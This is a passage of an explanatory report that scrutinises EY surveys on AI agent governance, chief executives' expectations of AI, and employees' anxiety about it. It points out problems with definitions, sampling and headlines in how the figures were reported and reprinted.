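The figure is low partly because organizations had to meet every condition, and many met only some. For example, 65% could immediately stop an agent or revoke its access, but 44% could stop an agent without being able to detect a problem in time. EY reasonably pointed out that being able to stop an agent is of little use if nobody knows when to do it.

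The numbers vary widely with the definition used. In a survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, Deloitte found that 21% had a "mature" governance model for AI agents. In EY's Pulse a year earlier, 85% of companies were putting continuous monitoring of agents in place. The Pulse asked about measures that companies were implementing, while the later survey asked whether monitoring covered most or all agents. That difference probably explains the later survey's lower figure better than a sharp drop in monitoring would. Figures for human review also depend on the definition. At 62% of organizations, qualified people oversaw most or all agents, but only 23% did this consistently for every agent.

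Only 46% of chief executives believed that their organization could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67% of other C-suite executives. Either many chief executives underestimate their organization's ability to do this, or their colleagues overestimate it.

Telecommunications did best, with 17 of 92 organizations meeting all three conditions, followed by banking and capital markets with 15 of 137. In health care, none of 93 did. EY says this is because telecom companies and banks run operations centers around the clock and have to follow rules on recovering from failures, which is plausible. The telecom result is clearly above the average, but the banks' lead is less certain because their 11% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

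### Do connected controls save money?

EY compared the 105 organizations that had the chain of control with the other 1,649. For groups of these sizes, chance could produce gaps of 9 or 10 points.

| | With chain of control | Others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name time or cost savings as a leading benefit of agents | 64% | 39% | 25 |
| Trust agents with financial transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% | 21 |
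| Let agents start financial transactions | 39% | 20% | 19 |
| Stopped every incorrect action before it took effect | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Put efficiency gains into technology or business transformation | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Put efficiency gains into new products, services or business models | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Put efficiency gains into customer experience or service quality | 66% | 56% | 10 |

(The fourth row covers only organizations that had seen incorrect actions. If these were equally common in both groups, chance could produce a gap of about 11 or 12 points in that row.)

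The difference on savings is much larger than chance would produce. The two 10-point differences on reinvestment are borderline, and the evidence for them is even weaker if only some organizations answered those questions.

However, the savings question doesn't support EY's headline that organizations with connected controls are "more likely to report greater savings". Respondents chose the most valuable results of using agents, and more of those with the chain of control chose savings, but they didn't report how much they had saved. An organization that saved $10 million but valued faster service more would not choose savings, while one that saved $1 million and got nothing else from its agents would.

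Another possible explanation is that the savings come from delegating more tasks to agents. Organizations with the chain of control were about twice as likely to let agents start financial transactions, so their agents probably do more work. EY could reply that good controls make it safe to delegate. It could test whether delegation explains the savings by comparing organizations that give their agents similar authority, but the smaller group has only 105 organizations, so the results would be very imprecise.

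The evidence on incorrect actions is more relevant to safety. Organizations with the chain of control had problems and near misses as often as the others, but were more likely to stop every incorrect action in time. The true difference may be larger than 15 points, since organizations with poor detection could miss some of the actions that took effect. Among the organizations with the chain of control that reported incorrect actions, about a quarter had at least one take effect.

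Several outlets reprinted EY's announcement. The German financial site FinanzNachrichten.de ran the release by EY (2026) under its original headline, and Europa Press' *Organizaciones con controles de agentes de IA tienen más probabilidades de reportar* (2026) appeared in a press release section. EconoTimes wrote its own story, which included a warning about cause and effect that EY (2026) had placed well below the headline of its release. GameBusiness.jp also reported EY's caution that organizations already succeeding with agents may be the ones that invest in controls, and that the chain of control is not an audit or assurance standard.

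## What chief executives and employees say about AI at work

EY surveys 1,200 chief executives every quarter for its CEO Outlook. FT Longitude, the Financial Times Group's research and content marketing division, runs the anonymous online survey. About 40% of the companies have annual revenue below $1 billion and would have been too small for the Responsible AI Pulse. Most of the questions are about growth, acquisitions and politics, and EY changes the ones on AI from edition to edition.

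### Chief executives in 2023

In summer 2023, EY asked the chief executives whether they agreed with five statements about AI. EY's *If AI holds the answers, are CEOs asking the right strategic questions?* (2023) and a summary in FutureCFO give these shares:

- AI is a "force for good" that makes business more efficient and so benefits everyone (65%).
- New roles and careers will make up for the jobs that AI replaces (66%).
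- Business needs to focus much more on the ethics of AI (67%).
- More needs to happen to stop "bad actors" from using AI for cyberattacks or disinformation (65%).
- Companies and society aren't doing enough to manage AI's unintended consequences (64%).

Two of these statements are hopeful and three are worried, yet nearly the same share agreed with each, and between 23% and 25% were neutral on each. Many chief executives may really have held both views, but some were probably agreeing with whatever they read, and few people would object to stopping bad actors. EY could have checked whether people were agreeing automatically by wording some statements the opposite way.

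Hinks (2023), in *Most business leaders see AI as a ‘force for good’*, wrote that the respondents came from 150 countries, but the survey covered 21. EY works in roughly 150 countries.

According to EY's *Is the AI buzz creating too much noise for CEOs* (2023), 70% of chief executives said by October 2023 that they had to act on generative AI immediately to avoid giving competitors an advantage. But 68% said uncertainty made it hard to move quickly. Only 38% had finished assessing how to govern the risks of AI, and another 48% had started.

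EY's reports on the January and May 2026 editions of the CEO Outlook don't include the questions about ethics, bad actors and unintended consequences, so they can't show whether chief executives worry about these issues more or less than they did in 2023.

### Did AI projects meet expectations?

In the January 2026 edition of EY's survey of chief executives, *How do CEOs reimagine enterprises for a future that keeps rewriting itself?* (2026), 20% said their companies' AI initiatives had performed significantly above expectations, 58% said somewhat above and 19% said in line. Another 2% were disappointed. In the next edition, 80% planned to spend more on AI in 2026 than in 2025, and 1% planned to spend less.

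A survey by another consultancy found much more uncertainty. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026), produced with the New York Stock Exchange, 53% of chief executives said it was too early to assess the return on AI, up from 41% in 2025. Two-thirds were still mainly planning or piloting it. EY's January question had no "too early to tell" option, so chief executives who didn't know yet had to choose another answer. A project can also beat low expectations without earning back its cost.

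The May question made it even harder to report a lack of results. EY asked where AI was having the "most measurable" impact and listed eight areas. According to EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), no more than 1% said they were still piloting AI, and no more than 1% said they had seen no measurable impact. Yet only 11% said that their company linked AI's impact to its financial reporting and that senior management regularly reviewed it.

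### Do fewer chief executives expect job cuts?

EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026), the release on the May edition, said that only 20% of chief executives expected AI to reduce hiring, "down from 46% in 2024". Brightmine made this comparison its headline. But the 46% seems to come from a different question. In January, EY's *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (2026) gave the same figure for chief executives who expected AI to reduce headcount.

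| Date EY gives | Share | What they expected | Period | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 46% | AI investment will reduce headcount | Not stated | Not stated |
| December 2025 | 24% | AI investment will reduce headcount | Probably the coming year | Not stated |
| March–April 2026 | 20% | "Reducing hiring in certain roles" | Next three years | Up to two |

The different dates given for the 46% figure probably refer to one survey, because FT Longitude did the research for the January 2025 edition in November and December 2024. EY's release for that edition, *CEOs undeterred by uncertain business landscape as confidence in growth outlook rises* (2025), doesn't include that figure. Its only figure on job cuts is the 42% who said falling profitability could lead to them.

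Hiring and headcount can move separately, since a company may stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, or dismiss some staff while hiring others. The limit of two answers matters more, because a chief executive who expected to redesign roles, retrain staff and hire less had to leave one of these out. Redesigning roles and retraining staff were the most popular answers, at 44% and 42%. EY's *Australian CEOs prioritise reskilling over job cuts as AI adoption accelerates* (2026) described the answers as rankings. The 20% who chose reduced hiring therefore put it among the two main changes, and the share who expected any reduction could be much larger.

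The fall from 46% to 24% may be real, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points between two samples of 1,200. But neither EY's January 2026 release nor the full report includes the question, so readers can't check whether it stayed the same.

A fifth of the CEOs surveyed named reduced hiring as a main effect of AI, so Andrea Guerzoni, who leads EY-Parthenon, goes too far in concluding that CEOs "do not currently see AI as a substitute for human labor". The Oliver Wyman Forum found that the share of chief executives reducing junior roles had doubled since 2025, while the share keeping headcount flat had risen from 31% to 45%. A company could do both by replacing fewer of the junior staff who leave and hiring more experienced people.

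### Where AI and regulation rank among risks

In May 2026, EY asked chief executives to choose up to two of eight risks to their business over the next year. Geopolitical tension came first, and 56% chose it. "Technology disruption, including AI-related risks" was third on the list, and regulatory or policy uncertainty was seventh.

These ranks are weak evidence of how dangerous chief executives think AI is. FT Longitude surveyed them during a conflict in the Middle East, so many respondents probably used one of their two choices on geopolitics. In September 2025, when only 28% chose geopolitics, technology disruption and AI were among the top concerns. The July 2023 results aren't comparable with these ranks, because EY asked chief executives to rate five risks separately, and they could call all five serious. The January 2026 report has no risk ranking.

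EY also asked chief executives about the effect of current AI rules, and their answers were milder than its release suggests. Each could choose one answer, and 38% chose "some clarity but remains fragmented or is still evolving". The release described this group as citing fragmentation "as a barrier to scaling AI effectively", but the answer doesn't mention a barrier. Another 19% said the rules gave clear guidance, so 57% found at least some clarity in them. Thirty percent said the rules added compliance work and complexity, and no more than 13% chose the two harshest answers, that the rules limited innovation or put their company at a disadvantage abroad.

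### The AI Anxiety in Business Survey

EY US asked 1,000 American workers about AI between 5 and 16 October 2023. The main results, from EY (2023), were:

| Employees' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned about AI | 71% |
| Concerned that AI will make certain jobs obsolete | 75% |
| Anxious about AI replacing their own job | 65% |
| Anxious about not knowing how to use AI ethically | 65% |
| AI companies need to regulate themselves more | 81% |
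| Government needs a bigger role in regulating AI | 78% |
| AI will make them more efficient | 82% |

EY's headline referred to "the majority of US employees", but everyone in the sample had an office or desk job and was at least somewhat familiar with AI. The survey left out most nurses, drivers, and shop and factory workers, as well as office workers who knew little about AI. The respondents also seem unusually keen on the technology, since 67% had personally pushed their organization to adopt it. The stated margin of error of 3 points doesn't account for these differences between the sample and US employees as a whole.

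EY's full report, *How organizations can stop skyrocketing AI use from fueling anxiety*, shows that 77% of respondents trusted AI technologies, so at least 48% must have both trusted AI and been concerned about it. Although 65% were anxious about AI replacing their job, only 27% saw it as a personal competitor, and 45% saw it as a collaborator. People can have some anxiety about losing a job without thinking it likely.

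At least 59% of workers wanted both more self-regulation and a bigger government role, so most didn't treat the two as alternatives. EY collected the 78% figure before President Biden's executive order on AI and the political agreement on the EU's AI Act.

EY wrote in its release that 48% of workers were more concerned about AI than a year earlier, "and of those, 41% believe it is evolving too quickly". The widely repeated 41% is easy to misread because it applies only to the more concerned group, which makes it about 20% of the whole sample (0.41 × 0.48 = 0.197). The share of all workers who thought AI was evolving too quickly could be higher, because EY gave no figure for the other 52%. Similarly, the 17% who knew someone whose job AI had replaced were 17% of the more concerned group, or about 8% of everyone surveyed.

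### How the 2023 figures spread

HR Dive, a trade publication, summarized the survey and added outside context, including a Conference Board finding that only 26% of organizations had a policy on generative AI. It described the respondents as employees "with experience using the technology", although EY required only that they be somewhat familiar with it. Intelligent CIO's *Research reveals the majority of US employees feel ‘AI anxiety’* copies EY's release almost word for word.

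Poland Insight's *The Rise of AI Anxiety* (2024) called EY's survey "the latest EY study" on a page dated 5 October 2024, almost a year after the fieldwork, though that may be the date someone saved the page, not its publication date. The article also says that 90% of respondents used AI daily. In EY's survey, 90% worked for an organization that had adopted at least one AI technology, whether or not they used it themselves. The article describes the sample without mentioning office jobs or familiarity with AI, so readers would think the survey covered American workers in general.

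### Workers and AI agents in 2025

In the Agentic AI Workplace Survey, 84% of desk workers were eager to use agents in their role, 56% worried about their job security working alongside them, and 51% worried that agents would make their job obsolete (EY, 2025). At least 40% must have been both eager and worried about job security. These attitudes are compatible, since an employee may enjoy handing dull work to an agent and still wonder what the employer will do with the time saved. EY called the results a "paradox", and Crowdfund Insider repeated EY's description of them as a "disconnect".

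Job security worried 65% of workers who managed no one and 48% of managers. That 17-point gap is larger than the 6 points or so that chance could produce between groups of this size. It also affects the overall figure of 56%, because 586 of the 1,148 respondents were managers. If only a fifth of desk workers managed people, the overall figure would be about 62%.

The share of respondents who feared losing their jobs was 65% in the 2023 survey and 51% in the 2025 survey, but the surveys differed too much for these figures to establish a decline. The first was about AI in general and included office workers at companies of any size, while the second was about agents and covered six industries, at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion.

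EY used the 2025 results to argue that employers should communicate better. At organizations that clearly explained their strategy on agents, 92% of workers said agents had helped their team's productivity, 30 percentage points more than at other organizations. But the gap may partly reflect the reverse effect, since companies whose agents work well have more to explain and their employees may remember the explanation more favorably. BioSpectrum Jobs' *EY Study Shows Strong Agentic AI Interest but Weak Organizational Strategy* (2025) reprinted EY's release almost unchanged.

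### The Work Reimagined survey

EY's global Work Reimagined survey covered 15,000 employees and 1,500 employers in 29 countries in August 2025. EY (2025) reported that 88% of employees used AI at work, but only 5% used it in advanced ways that transformed their work. Among employees, 37% worried that relying too much on AI could erode their skills, and only 12% received enough AI training to get the full benefit.

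The release's headline also doesn't match its text. According to the headline, companies are missing out on "up to 40% of AI productivity gains", but according to the text, AI could bring "up to 40% more" gains. If a company now gains 100 hours, 40% more would be 140 hours, so it is missing 29% of the possible total. To be missing 40%, it would need a possible total of 167 hours.

Sixty-four percent of employees reported heavier workloads, but not necessarily because of AI. EY attributed the increase to "pressure to perform", which can have many causes. Business Insider also cautioned that employees' perceptions aren't a fully accurate measure of workload.

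Some of the national samples are very small. EY (2025) lists 75 employees and 15 employers in each of Norway, Denmark and Finland. The margin of error in each country would be about 11 percentage points for employees and 25 for employers.

### How other surveys of workers compare

Other organizations' surveys also find widespread job insecurity. Fortune (2026) reported on a global survey from late summer 2025 by ADP Research, part of a payroll company. Only 18% of employees who managed no one felt that their job was safe, compared with 21% of frontline managers. In EY's survey of desk workers at about the same time, 65% of those who managed no one reported worrying about job security when working alongside AI agents, leaving 35% who didn't. ADP's 18% is lower than that 35% partly because people can feel unsafe for reasons other than AI, such as a weak economy. Some people may also not feel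 that their job is safe, even though they don't actively worry about it.

The differences are larger for AI use. A CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll in August 2026 found that three in ten workers used AI every day at work (SurveyMonkey, 2026). A year earlier, EY had written that 88% of employees used AI "in their daily work". EY surveyed only people at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, and its 88% probably includes people who use AI once a week or less. SurveyMonkey also found that how AI affected workers' sense of job security depended on how much they used it. This is another reason not to apply EY's 2023 results, which came from people familiar with AI, to the whole workforce.

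Workers' fears and chief executives' plans are also less contradictory than they look. The 56% in EY's survey who worried about losing their jobs didn't necessarily expect to lose them, and chief executives were describing plans for whole companies. A company can keep its headcount steady while eliminating some people's jobs and creating others that they aren't qualified for.

Employees and leaders may also know different things about the same company. SurveyMonkey found that most companies still had no official AI policy, while 98% of the large companies in EY's September 2026 survey of decision-makers had one. Company size probably explains much of this difference, but some employees may not know that their employer has a policy. In the 2023 survey, 84% of senior leaders said their organization was developing its own AI technology for employees, but only 42% of junior employees said so.
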